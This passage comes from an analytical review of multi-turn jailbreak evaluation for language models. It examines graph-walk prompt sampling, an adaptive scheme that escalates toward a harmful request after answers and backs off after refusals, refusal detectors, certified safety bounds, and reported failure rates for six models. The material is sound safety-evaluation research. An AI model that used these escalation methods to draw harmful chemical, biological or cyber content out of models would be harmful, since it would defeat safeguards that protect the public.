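Pr(next prompt is w, given v and S) = 1 / (number of prompts in N(v) but not in S)

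Any other prompt has probability zero. If v has ten neighbours and the conversation has already used two of them, each of the other eight has a probability of 1/8. The framework allows unequal probabilities in both rules, but Wang and colleagues used equal ones in their experiments.

### Choosing the last prompt first

Wang and colleagues sample paths through the graph in reverse. They pick the last prompt, then one of its neighbours to come just before it, and so on back to the first. They then send the sequence to the model in the normal order. This lets them control how the conversation ends, which is where they most expect a harmful answer. The last prompt can be any in the pool in the "vanilla" version, but in the "harmful target" version its similarity to the original harmful request must be between 0.4 and 0.8.

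A forward walk would give a different distribution of last prompts, even though the edges have no direction. For example, a pool might have five prompts, with edges only between one of them, the hub, and each of the other four. If two-prompt walks run backward, one conversation in five ends at the hub, because the last prompt is drawn uniformly. If they run forward, four in five end there, because every walk that starts at an outer prompt has to go to the hub next.

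A walk ends early if the conversation has already used every neighbour of the current prompt, in which case the process moves to a terminal state. Wang and colleagues define the scheme over full-length walks only, dividing the probability of each by the total probability of all full-length walks. An evaluator can get the same distribution by rejection sampling, which means discarding any walk that ends early and starting again with a new last prompt.

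Retrying from the same last prompt after a dead end changes how often each last prompt appears in the finished conversations, compared with starting afresh. Suppose the evaluator is equally likely to draw either of two last prompts, X and Y, and walks back from X reach full length half the time while walks back from Y always do. A third of the finished conversations will end with X if the evaluator draws a new last prompt after each dead end, but half will if the evaluator keeps the same one and tries again.

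Dead ends can also exclude prompts from the test altogether. A five-prompt walk cannot include a prompt with no neighbours, or any prompt in a group of four that connect only to one another. Evaluators should therefore report how many prompts in the pool a full-length walk can reach, because a clean result provides no evidence about the rest.

### A failure that needs one prompt right after another

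Suppose that the target model fails whenever prompt B comes directly after prompt A, and never otherwise. A five-prompt conversation has four places where the pair could occur. Under uniform sampling from 100 prompts, the chance of finding A and then B in any one of those places is 1/100 × 1/99, so the chance per conversation is:

4 × 1/100 × 1/99 = 0.04%

Now suppose that every prompt has ten neighbours and that there is an edge between A and B. The chance of B being in a given position is still about 1/100, but only ten prompts can come before it, and A is one of them:

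4 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.4%

| Scheme | Failure rate | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure | Chance of seeing it in 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random node | 0.04% | about 7,400 | 2% |
| Graph path, A and B linked | 0.4% | about 750 | 18% |
| Graph path, A and B not linked | 0% | no number is enough | 0% |

At five answers per conversation, the edge between A and B reduces the cost from about 37,000 answers to about 3,700.

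The walk produces linked pairs more often because it never produces unlinked ones. Every five-prompt conversation contains four consecutive pairs, whatever the scheme. Random node spreads them over all 9,900 possible ordered pairs, while the walk spreads them over only the 1,000 linked ones. If the failing pair were equally likely to be any of the 9,900, the two schemes would have the same average chance of producing it in a given conversation. So the walk is better only if failures are more common between linked prompts than between prompts in general.

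An evaluator who isn't sure of that can mix the schemes. If one conversation in five uses random-node sampling and the rest follow paths through the graph, it takes about 910 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a linked pair. It takes about 37,000 to have the same chance of seeing an unlinked pair, which graph paths alone would never produce.

Requiring conversations to end on a harmful target helps further if B is one of the permitted last prompts. With 20 such prompts, the conversation ends with A and then B at least 0.5% of the time (1/20 × 1/10), so 600 conversations are enough. If B isn't one of them, the pair can occur only earlier in the conversation. A missing edge from A to B matters less if A only has to come somewhere before B, because a walk may still reach B from A through other prompts.

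### Whether people converse this way

Wang and colleagues use similarity edges to capture realistic conversational flow. Data on what people send to chatbots only partly supports this choice. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts users' messages in WildChat by type. Of the messages after the opening one, about 55% were new requests, 36% were further attempts at the same request with feedback on the answer, 7% were further attempts without feedback, and 2% were positive feedback.

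Some new requests change the subject completely, but the graph has few or no edges between prompts on different subjects. Feedback refers to what the model has just written, so it can't be written in advance. A user who tries again without feedback may send a near-duplicate of the first request, which the upper limit of 0.8 rules out. However, most WildChat users had no harmful purpose, and an attacker steering towards a particular answer may keep to the subject more closely than they did.

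There is also some evidence that consecutive prompts can be too similar. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that consecutive messages were more alike in conversations between language models than in chats between people. A graph that requires similarity at every step could produce conversations more coherent than real ones.

The main alternative is to have a language model play the user, as Anthropic did and as Salmani and Lewis did. A simulated user can respond to what the target model writes, but *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that chat assistants make unrealistic users because they are too cooperative and orderly. Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real users used 34 words to convey each part of a task, 40% fewer than any simulator tested. Ordinary assistants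 playing users also repeated themselves more and revealed more of the task in their first message than people did. A model trained to imitate users came closest to real conversations.

Evaluators can measure how realistic simulated conversations are. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares sets of real and simulated conversations on eight features, including length, intent, emotion and errors. The same comparison would work for a sample of graph walks. Realism matters most for estimation, since an evaluator who only wants examples of failures can use an unrealistic conversation as long as it makes the model fail.

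### Who chooses the graph

The evaluator chooses the prompt writers, the embedding model, the similarity limits and the permitted last prompts, and each choice can change the failure rate. Suppose that A and B in the example have a similarity of 0.45. Raising the lower limit from 0.4 to 0.5 would remove the edge between them and cut the measured failure rate from 0.4% to zero, with no change to the model. A developer could make these choices to get a low rate, so readers need the graph to interpret a published rate.

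Wang and colleagues tested lower limits from 0.2 to 0.5 and upper limits from 0.7 to 1.0 and found that their results did not change significantly, but they tested only one harmful request on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. With 50 conversations, an observed failure rate of 40% has a 95% interval from 26% to 55%, so they could have missed fairly large differences. Varying the pool size from 50 to 150 prompts had only a modest effect.

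The source of the prompts may be a bigger concern. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large wrote two thirds of the original prompts and also came out as the riskiest of the six models tested. They may be less safe than the others, but a model might also be more likely to answer questions worded the way it would word them. Using prompts from models outside the test would help separate these explanations.

### Writing the scheme as a program

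*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, introduces a programming language that makes such schemes easier to write down and inspect. An evaluator specifies the graph, the rule for each draw, the judge's condition and the number of trials, and the software runs the trials and calculates the interval. A graph path takes one line per draw, and a small edit makes each draw depend on whether the model refused the last prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues also use the language to test how models that interpret images respond to driving scenes.

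The example Lumos program for graph paths differs from Wang and colleagues' scheme in two ways. It draws the first prompt first and walks forward, so well-connected prompts tend to come later in the conversation instead of earlier. It also doesn't handle walks that run out of neighbours. Drawing from an empty set is an error in Lumos, so the evaluator has to decide what to do in that case. Neither difference is hard to fix, and both are easier to spot in a few lines of code than in a description of the method.

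Lumos makes trials independent by starting each one from the same initial state with fresh random numbers. Outside tools must also carry nothing over from one trial to the next, such as cached answers, and must behave the same way throughout the test. If a company hosts the judge and updates it halfway through, the trials no longer measure the same thing, even though the program will still produce an interval. Running the test through Lumos adds little computing time. Chaudhary and colleagues found that calls to the target model took up 99% of the total.

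### Bounding risk by transitions between modes

Sampling paths through a graph gives an average over the conversations it can draw, so it doesn't bound what a skilled attacker could achieve. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) instead seek a lower bound on the probability that every turn of a conversation stays safe against any attacker who keeps within stated limits.

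Multiplying the per-turn probabilities gives the simplest bound. If every turn has at least a 95% chance of being safe, whatever came before it, then the chance that ten turns are all safe is at least 0.95^10, or about 60%. For 50 turns, the bound falls to about 8%. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, because the turns are independent in some systems.

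Their improvement is to group conversations into modes, which are clusters of similar dialogue histories, and to treat turns that stay within a mode separately from turns that cross into another. If the modes don't overlap and a conversation of k turns crosses between them at most t times, the bound is:

probability that all k turns are safe ≥ (1 − d)^(k − t) × g^t

Here 1 − d is a lower bound on the probability that a turn stays both safe and within its mode, and g is a lower bound on the probability that a crossing is safe. In their example, a conversation has 20 turns and three crossings, with 1 − d = 0.98 and g = 0.7. The bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or 24%. They compare this with 0.9^20, or 12%, which uses a worst-case figure of 0.9 for every turn.

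The comparison isn't quite consistent. A crossing is also a turn, so if some crossings are safe only 70% of the time, the worst turn can't be safe 90% of the time. With 0.7 as the worst case, simple multiplication gives 0.08%, which makes the new bound look far better. But that advantage depends on there being at most three crossings. If an attacker could change mode at every turn, the new bound would also fall to 0.08%.

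The gains in the experiments were modest. For GPT-4o over five turns, the full method gave a lower bound of 55% on the chance of staying safe, compared with 44% from multiplication. The model stayed safe in 78% of trials when the attack escalated gradually from harmless questions. For Llama 2 7B over 20 turns, the bound was 2% and the observed rate was 22%.

The guarantee covers only attackers who change a few characters of a reference message (up to five in the main tests). It doesn't cover those who reword a request or approach it gradually, as the attacks imitated by graph walks do. No observed safety rate in the gradual attacks fell below the bound, but this was not a demanding test because the bounds were 18 to 30 percentage points lower than the observed rates. Liu and colleagues also derived their modes from 500 safe conversations, using the same embedding model that Wang and colleagues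 used for their edges. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these modes may not cover the states an attack would reach.

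## Walks that respond to the model's refusals

An evaluator who follows the graph-path rule can write the whole conversation before the target model answers. A person looking for harmful information would adjust along the way, pressing on while the model answers and backing off when it refuses. Wang and colleagues imitate this behavior with a scheme they call "adaptive with rejection".

### The rule

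The scheme uses the same graph of related prompts and adds one number per prompt, its similarity to the original harmful request. A conversation then runs as follows:

1. Draw the first prompt uniformly from the pool and send it.
2. Decide whether the reply is a refusal.
3. Split the current prompt's unused neighbours into "closer" ones, which are at least as similar to the harmful request as the current prompt is, and "farther" ones, which are less similar.
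4. After an answer, give each closer neighbour a weight of 2.5 and each farther one a weight of 1. After a refusal, swap the weights.
5. Draw the next prompt in proportion to the weights, send it with the conversation so far, and go back to step 2 until the conversation has five prompts.

In the notation of the graph-path rule, where v is the current prompt and S is the set of prompts used so far:

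Pr(next prompt is w, given v, S and the reply) = (weight of w) / (total weight of the prompts in N(v) but not in S)

This walk has to run forward, because nobody can know whether the model will refuse a prompt until the model has seen the earlier prompts.

Suppose the current prompt has ten unused neighbours, four closer and six farther. A plain walk moves closer 40% of the time. After an answer, each closer neighbour has a weight of 2.5 and each farther one a weight of 1. The totals are 10 and 6, so the chance of moving closer is 10/16, or 62.5%. After a refusal, the weights are swapped. The totals are then 4 and 15, so the chance is 4/19, or about 21%.

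Only the ratio of the two weights matters, since doubling both changes nothing. For the same ten neighbours, other ratios would give:

| Ratio of weights | Chance of moving closer after an answer | Chance of moving closer after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain walk) | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 31% |
| 2.5 (default) | 62.5% | 21% |
| 3.5 | 70% | 16% |

Wang and colleagues tried ratios from 1.5 to 3.5 on one harmful request. The results changed only moderately, and the highest failure rates usually came at ratios between 2 and 3. With 50 conversations per setting, the intervals are too wide to show that any of these ratios is best.

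The weights apply to each neighbour separately, so their effect depends on where the walk is. A prompt that already resembles the harmful request tends to have few closer neighbours. With one closer and nine farther, the chance of moving closer after an answer is only 22%. If all the neighbours are farther, they all have the same weight, so the reply makes no difference to the next step. The conversation therefore doesn't move steadily towards the harmful request, even if the model answers every prompt.

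"Closer" also means more similar in meaning, which is only a rough guide to danger. A question about the history of a crime could score higher than a bland technical question whose answer would help a criminal more.

Wang and colleagues rank this as the most skilled of their simulated attackers, but it learns only whether the model refused, and it can only pick from existing prompts. It can't reword a refused prompt or follow up on something in the reply.

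### Which conversations are still possible

Every neighbour has a nonzero weight, so the scheme can produce any conversation that an unrestricted graph path can, though it favours some branches over others.

This scheme makes some conversations much rarer than they would be in a plain forward walk. At each step, a neighbour keeps at least 40% of its plain-walk probability. A five-prompt conversation has four steps, so, ignoring dead ends, its probability could fall to 0.4^4 of the plain-walk value, or about 1/39. The probability falls most for conversations in which the user keeps pressing after refusals and backs off after answers. If a model complies only when users ignore its refusals, this scheme could need many more trials than a plain walk to reveal it.

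A stricter version of the rule does exclude some conversations. The Lumos paper (Chaudhary et al.) describes the scheme as if the next prompt *must* be closer after an answer and farther after a refusal. One of the paper's examples is a graph with seven prompts and eight edges, where each conversation has three prompts. A plain walk on that graph can produce 22 conversations. If the model answers everything, the strict rule allows only the seven that get closer at every step. If the model refuses everything, the rule allows the same seven in reverse order. The two models would share no conversations, whereas under the weights of 2.5 and 1, all 22 would remain possible for both.

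Under the strict rule, an evaluator can never find a failure that requires pressing on after a refusal, however many trials they run. The rule also creates more dead ends, because a walk cannot continue if the model answers the prompt closest to the harmful request. Evaluators who report an "adaptive" result should therefore state which version they used.

### What counts as a trial

Each reply affects the choice of the next prompt, but whole conversations are still independent trials, so the Clopper-Pearson interval applies just as it does with uniform sampling. It would no longer apply if the evaluator changed the rule for choosing prompts from one conversation to the next, for example by raising the weights after a run of harmless conversations.

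Counting each turn as a separate trial would make the result look too precise. Suppose a model fails on every turn in 5 of 50 five-turn conversations and on no turn in the other 45. Five failures in 50 conversations give a 95% interval from 3.3% to 21.8%. Treating the same data as 25 failures in 250 turns would give 6.6% to 14.4%, which is less than half as wide, although the evaluator has no more information.

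An evaluator also cannot work out the failure rate for conversations from the rates for individual turns. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, uses the standard upper bound on the chance of at least one failure, which is the sum of the chances at each turn. With five turns and a 10% failure rate at each, the rate for whole conversations is at most 50%. It would be 41% if the turns were independent, but only 10% if the same conversations failed at every turn.

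For harms that require several steps, assuming the steps are independent can make the risk look too low. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that must pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task. In its example, one hidden factor decides whether an agent's attempts all succeed or all fail. If that factor is favourable 10% of the time, each of two milestones has a 10% success rate when tested separately. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 10%.

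### Each model gets its own mix of conversations

The graph-path rule gives every model the same distribution of prompts, but the adaptive rule chooses prompts partly based on the model's refusals. Two models' failure rates under the adaptive rule therefore come from different mixes of conversations.

In the worked step, suppose two models would each fail half the time on any closer prompt and never on a farther one. Model A has just answered and model B has just refused, so the next prompt is closer with probability 0.625 for A and 0.21 for B. Halving these gives failure rates on the next turn of 31% for A and about 11% for B. The two models are equally safe on any given next prompt, but B is less likely to get a closer one. B's lower rate shows that an attacker who backs off after refusals would succeed less often against B, but it doesn't show what would happen with an attacker who persists.

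The difference may be small for models with similar refusal rates. Wang and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, refused roughly 20% of prompts in their samples and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly 15%. If those rates applied at the step in the worked example, the chances of moving closer to the harmful request would be 54% and 56%, compared with 62.5% for a model that never refuses. But refusals are probably more common near that request, so the two mixes could differ more there.

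When a model refuses only 15% or 20% of prompts, the scheme mostly acts as a constant pull towards the harmful request. It could be compared with a walk that always gives closer neighbours the higher weight, whatever the reply. If that walk found as many failures, reacting to refusals would be adding little. Wang and colleagues do not include such a walk among the four distributions they compare.

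An evaluator could compare two models on the same prompts by recording the conversations drawn for each model and sending those prompts to the other. Doing this in both directions avoids favouring the model whose refusals shaped the conversations. Because the probability of every step is known, the evaluator could also use importance sampling to estimate the plain-walk rate from the adaptive results.

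In a conversation, whether the model refuses depends on the current prompt, the earlier exchange and chance, but Wang and colleagues make it depend only on the current prompt in their formula. An exact description would need the whole transcript as its state, not just the current prompt and the set of used prompts. The simplification doesn't affect the interval, because the evaluator runs real conversations and never has to calculate their overall probabilities.

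Other adaptive tests don't use a formula for the next prompt. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests AI companions, a language model plays the user and writes each message in response to what the companion has said. The researchers tell only the user model which kind of unsafe behaviour they are testing for. They generated a separate set of 1,300 dialogues for each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), so the long dialogues don't reuse the openings of short ones.

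A simulated user like this can react to anything in a reply, which makes it more flexible than a walk through fixed prompts. But its sampling distribution is implicit in the user model and its instructions, so readers have no formula showing which conversations the test would almost never produce. The distribution also depends on the target model, since the simulated user responds to the target's replies.

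Both approaches give an average for one style of questioning. Liu and colleagues' lower bound covers adaptive questioners, within its limits, because it is based on the worst route through the conversation's modes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also allow for adaptation, but their guarantee requires the limit on each step's success rate to hold after every possible history, which they say their tests can't check. An average failure rate from an adaptive walk is much easier to obtain, but it can't rule out a better questioning strategy.

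### When refusals mislead

The rule assumes that the model is more likely to refuse more harmful requests. An answer suggests that the conversation can move closer to the harmful request without triggering a refusal, and a refusal suggests that it has moved too close.

If a model never refuses, the walk always gives closer neighbours the higher weight and becomes the constant pull described above. This may be common in some fields. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, sent 631 requests for toxin designs to 32 models. Twenty models refused fewer than 5% of them, including ten that refused none, while five refused more than 90%. The model gpt-oss-120b refused only 2.7% of these requests, far below its rate in Wang and colleagues' conversations, so a refusal rate measured on one set of prompts may not hold for another.

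A model can also answer without causing harm. Quan and colleagues used software to check whether each response contained a plausible protein that was likely to be toxic. Among the ten models that refused nothing, the share of responses that passed every check ranged from 0% to 24.4%. Some of these models complied but lacked the capability to help. The adaptive rule would count all ten as answering, so the walk would treat them identically.

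A model that refuses harmless questions causes the opposite problem, because each needless refusal makes the walk favour even milder prompts and so makes the test easier. The model's failure rate may be low partly because the walk seldom reached the prompts on which it would have failed. One way to check is to compare refusal rates for the prompts most and least similar to the harmful request. If the rates are about the same, the refusals give little information about which prompts are dangerous.

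Evasive answers are harder to classify. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes how Chinese models respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating official positions, without explicitly refusing. If the evaluator counts such a response as an answer, the walk moves closer to the harmful request even though the model has in effect declined.

The evaluator therefore needs written rules for borderline replies. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a reply that gives a disclaimer and then the harmful content counts as compliance, and one that stays on topic but omits the usable details counts as a refusal. A reply that only asks for clarification counts as ambiguous. Wang and colleagues' rule has no ambiguous category, but an evaluator could add one that gives all neighbours equal weight.

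A model may give an unsafe response even after a clear refusal. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 three-turn medical conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Of the 2,915 that began with a safe response, 61% later produced an unsafe one. About a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second response had a safe third one. Not every safe response is a refusal, but the results suggest that a model's latest reply is a poor predictor of its later ones. The adaptive rule partly accounts for this by checking again at every turn.

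### Detecting refusals

The scheme needs a refusal detector as well as a judge. The judge may label a harmless conversation as a failure or miss a real failure, while a mistake by the detector changes which prompt the scheme is likely to choose next. The interval is still valid when the detector makes mistakes, but it applies to the scheme with that particular detector.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the main ways to detect refusals: searching for stock phrases, using a classifier trained to recognise them, or asking a general-purpose language model. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, Wang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't".

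Phrase matching can be less accurate than a trained classifier. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on responses to XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the WildGuard classifier.

A detector that missed nearly half of all refusals would, on average, cancel the scheme's response to them. In the worked step, the chance of moving closer to the harmful request is 21% after a detected refusal and 62.5% after a missed one. If the detector missed 45% of refusals, the average chance after a real refusal would be about 40%, the same as in a plain walk. The extra weight after answers would remain, so the scheme would still push towards the harmful request but would lose its intended tendency to back off after refusals.

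Phrase matching still has advantages. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends it as more reproducible than proprietary judges and cites earlier work in which it came close to human judgments on XSTest. Phrase matching also costs almost nothing and won't change halfway through a test, as a model hosted by another company might. But it relies on models using standard refusal phrases. For a model without instruction training, which doesn't reliably use them, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 0.4%, compared with 3.2% from Llama Guard.

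Filters outside the model can also cause detection errors. Wang and colleagues attribute the low failure rates of Amazon's Nova Premier largely to built-in guardrails that often block unsafe content. If a filter returns a message that isn't on the detector's list, the scheme will treat the block as an answer and move closer. Evaluators should decide in advance how to classify such messages and test the detector on a sample of the target model's replies.

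### The extra cost

A five-prompt conversation needs four verdicts from the detector, because no prompt follows the last reply. Wang and colleagues covered 68 harmful requests in their main tests, with 50 conversations per request. This requires 17,000 answers and 13,600 refusal verdicts for each target model. The verdicts are practically free with phrase matching, but using a language model as the detector could noticeably increase the bill.

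The turns of any multi-turn test have to run in sequence, but here the evaluator must also wait for a verdict on each answer before choosing the next prompt. If an answer takes 20 seconds and a verdict takes two, a five-turn conversation lasts 108 seconds instead of 100. Separate conversations can run at the same time, so the total delay can stay small.

Dead ends waste model answers in an adaptive walk, whereas in a graph path the evaluator can find and discard them before contacting the model. If an adaptive walk gets stuck after its third prompt, the model has already answered three times. To match Wang and colleagues' distribution, the evaluator must discard that conversation and start again, even if one of the answers was harmful. Keeping only the unfinished conversations that contain failures would inflate the failure rate.

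## The schemes compared on the same models

Wang and colleagues used their framework, C3LLM, to run four sampling schemes on the same harmful requests and six models, so readers can compare schemes as well as models. The choice of scheme changed the failure rates a great deal, but the experiment's design makes it hard to tell why.

### Set-up and cost

The main tests used 68 HarmBench requests, 28 in the chemical and biological category and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations of five prompts under each scheme:

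- **Random draws with added text:** the random-node rule, except that each prompt has a 20% chance of coming after a jailbreak text meant to reduce refusals.
- **Plain path:** the "vanilla" graph path, which can end on any prompt.
- **Endpoint path:** a graph path whose last prompt must resemble the harmful request.
- **Adaptive rule:** the walk that reacts to refusals.

GPT-4o judged the answers, and Wang and colleagues calculated a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for each request and scheme. They don't report checking GPT-4o's judgments against human ones, which matters most for the safest models. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, a model that never failed would appear to fail in about 5% of five-answer conversations, or two or three out of 50.

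Testing one request under one scheme takes 250 answers from the target model, so the main tests needed 68,000 answers per model, or 408,000 for all six, not counting the judging. An evaluator could reduce this number by ending each conversation at its first harmful answer, since later turns can't change the result. *PsychoPass* (2026) used an automated attack that stops when it succeeds, and its successful conversations took an average of 3.3 turns out of a maximum of eight.

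The six models (Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1, Nova Premier, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b) all date from 2024 or 2025. The companion post by Wang and colleagues repeats the same results, and Chaudhary and colleagues refer readers to the original papers instead of testing newer models. The August 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues mostly used even older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The C3LLM figures are therefore useful for comparing schemes, but they don't show how risky current models are.

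### The failure rates

Wang and colleagues report the median lower bound and median upper bound across requests for each model and category, and the table gives these for four of the models. The number in brackets is how many failures out of 50 would produce roughly that interval. Some counts end in a half because the number of requests is even, so the median is the average of the two middle values.

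| Model and category | Random draws with added text | Plain path | Endpoint path | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, chemical and biological | 55–82% (35) | 22–50% (17.5) | 23–51% (18) | 21–49% (17) |
| DeepSeek-R1, cybercrime | 72–94% (42.5) | 47–75% (31) | 54–81% (34.5) | 54–81% (34.5) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chemical and biological | 21–49% (17) | 12–36% (11) | 20–46% (16) | 15–40% (13) |
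| Llama 3.3 70B, cybercrime | 37–66% (26) | 26–55% (20) | 43–72% (29) | 39–68% (27) |
| gpt-oss-120b, chemical and biological | 3–21% (4.5) | 7–29% (8) | 5–24% (6) | 10–34% (10) |
| gpt-oss-120b, cybercrime | 9–31% (9) | 23–51% (18) | 31–60% (22.5) | 32–61% (23) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, chemical and biological | 0–11% (1) | 0–11% (1) | 0–11% (1) | 0–11% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, cybercrime | 3–21% (4.5) | 12–37% (11.5) | 20–47% (16) | 20–47% (16) |

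Mistral Large resembled DeepSeek-R1, with medians from 23 to 39.5 failures. Nova Premier's medians never exceeded three.

Wang and colleagues also tested a third category, illegal activities, with fewer requests: 30 for Claude, gpt-oss and Llama, the first ten on the list for Mistral and DeepSeek, and none for Nova. They describe the results for Claude and gpt-oss as lower than in the other two categories, which is true of gpt-oss. Claude's median, however, was slightly higher than in the chemical and biological category under two schemes, the same under one and lower under another.

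The three categories give 17 combinations of model and category. The endpoint path had a higher median than the plain path in 13 of them, the same median in two, and a lower one in two (gpt-oss in the chemical and biological category and Claude in illegal activities). Wang and colleagues call the increase consistent, which slightly overstates a strong pattern. If the endpoint made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time, though this figure is rough because the combinations share prompts and so aren't independent.

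The adaptive rule also tended to beat the plain path, with a higher median in 12 combinations and a lower median in three. But it did no better than the endpoint path: its median was higher in six combinations, lower in eight and tied in three. An evaluator who can't run the adaptive rule may therefore lose little by using the endpoint path, which needs no refusal detector.

No scheme was the most effective for every model. Random draws with added text gave the highest failure rates for DeepSeek and Mistral in all three categories, but the lowest for gpt-oss in all three. Comparing figures obtained under different schemes is therefore risky. In the cybercrime category, gpt-oss failed more often than Claude under every scheme, but an evaluator who tested gpt-oss with random draws (9 failures) and Claude with the adaptive rule (16) would find that Claude failed more often.

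The gap between two models can also depend on the scheme. For a typical chemical or biological request, DeepSeek and Mistral each failed in about 35 of 50 conversations under random draws. Under the adaptive rule, DeepSeek failed in 17 and Mistral in 30.

In *PsychoPass*, a language model steered conversations of up to eight turns towards a harmful answer and could backtrack twice. This attack succeeded against gpt-oss 48% of the time, whereas the medians for gpt-oss in the table range from 9% to 46%. The requests in the two experiments weren't matched, so the scheme may not account for the whole difference.

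### Why the rates differ

Only the random draws included jailbreak text, so their results can't isolate the effect of linking related prompts. Each prompt had a 20% chance of including the text, so about two thirds of the random-draw conversations contained it at least once. The text could explain DeepSeek's high rate even if related prompts are more dangerous than unrelated ones. Running random draws without the text on all 68 requests would separate the two effects, but would require 17,000 more answers per model.

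For one request, Wang and colleagues varied the chance of adding the text to a prompt, from 0 to 100%. DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama generally failed more often when the text was added more often, although Llama's failure rate fell slightly when nearly every prompt had it. The text made little difference for Claude and gpt-oss. If the same is true of other requests, the text would explain much of the high random-draw rates for DeepSeek and Mistral. It would not explain why the paths found more failures for gpt-oss, and for Claude on cybercrime. Linking related prompts might explain this, but a single request is weak evidence for it.

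*MT-JailBench* (2026) describes a similar problem with multi-turn attacks in general. A method may succeed more often because it writes better prompts, makes better decisions during the conversation, or has a larger budget. C3LLM gives every scheme the same number of turns and conversations, which rules out a larger budget but not the other two explanations.

The endpoint path, for example, guarantees that every conversation includes at least one prompt close to the harmful request, while a plain path may include none. That prompt alone could cause the extra failures, regardless of the earlier turns. An evaluator could check this by sending the same last prompts in new conversations. Wang and colleagues show transcripts in which a model refused a prompt or answered it vaguely when it was sent alone, but gave harmful detail after earlier turns. These are chosen examples, though, and a model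 can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time by chance.

The adaptive rule differs from the plain path both in direction (forward instead of backward) and in how it responds to refusals. A forward walk with equal weights would show how much of the difference in their results comes from direction.

### How precise the comparison is

Fifty conversations are too few to show that a failure rate is below about 7%, or to make most comparisons between schemes on a single request. Claude's cybercrime medians correspond to failure rates of 23% on the plain path and 32% on the endpoint path. An evaluator would need about 380 conversations per scheme to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size on one request. Doing this for every request and scheme would take about 517,000 answers per model instead of 68,000.

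An evaluator who only wants to compare the schemes' average failure rates already has enough data. The 40 cybercrime requests provide 2,000 conversations per scheme for each model, so the average over those requests would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Because every scheme used the same requests, the evaluator could also compare schemes request by request, so that differences in the requests' danger don't obscure the result.

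The published medians of the intervals' endpoints describe roughly the middle request, so the results for the riskiest requests could be much worse without changing them. The medians also don't form a 95% interval for the average or median failure rate.

Two failure rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, as many in the table do. For example, Claude's cybercrime intervals for random draws (3–21%) and the endpoint path (20–47%) overlap slightly, but if the two schemes had the same failure rate on a request, a gap as large as 5 failures against 16 would arise less than 2% of the time.

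The main tests produced 1,632 intervals, one for each combination of six models, 68 requests and four schemes. At 95% confidence, up to about 80 of them could be expected to miss the true failure rate. A reader who picks out a model's worst request is more likely to have found one of these misses than one who looks at the median.

### Single prompts and fixed sequences

Wang and colleagues also compared their results with two simpler tests. In the first, they sent each of a request's 100 prompts alone and calculated the share that drew a harmful answer. In the second, they used 20 fixed sequences, each containing the five questions originally written around one person or book. They then counted how often the lower bound from C3LLM exceeded the simpler test's failure rate by more than five percentage points. With four schemes per request, the highest possible counts are 112 for the chemical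 and biological category and 160 for cybercrime.

| Model | Above single prompts, chemical and biological (of 112) | Above single prompts, cybercrime (of 160) | Above fixed sequences, chemical and biological (of 112) | Above fixed sequences, cybercrime (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 157 | 29 | 22 |
| Mistral Large | 100 | 151 | 30 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 143 | 14 | 17 |
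| gpt-oss-120b | 51 | 110 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 95 | 1 | 16 |
| Nova Premier | 52 | 44 | 3 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that single prompts substantially underestimate risk. But a five-prompt conversation gives the model five chances to fail, so it should have a higher failure rate even if the earlier turns have no effect. For example, if each answer independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, 41% of conversations would fail. Observing 20 failures in 50 conversations would then put the lower bound on the failure rate at 26%, far above the 10% for single prompts. A fairer baseline would be the chance that at least one of five separately sent prompts gets a harmful answer.

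*MultiBreak* (2026) gives some separate support for testing conversations. For the same harmful aims, its multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single prompts written by an attack model. The single prompts were designed to succeed on their own, but they differed from the conversations in wording as well as length.

The fixed sequences are a better comparison because they also have five prompts, and C3LLM's advantage over them is much smaller. Some of that advantage is probably noise, since 20 sequences give only a rough estimate. If both tests had a true failure rate of 50%, the lower bound would still be more than five points higher about 7% of the time, or in about 11 of 160 comparisons. The counts for DeepSeek and Mistral are well above that, but added text may be part of the reason. These are the models for which random draws with added text worked best, the fixed sequences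 had no such text, and the published counts don't separate the four schemes. For gpt-oss, the bound was higher in only three of 272 comparisons, so there is little sign that sampling from the graph found more failures than the original sequences.

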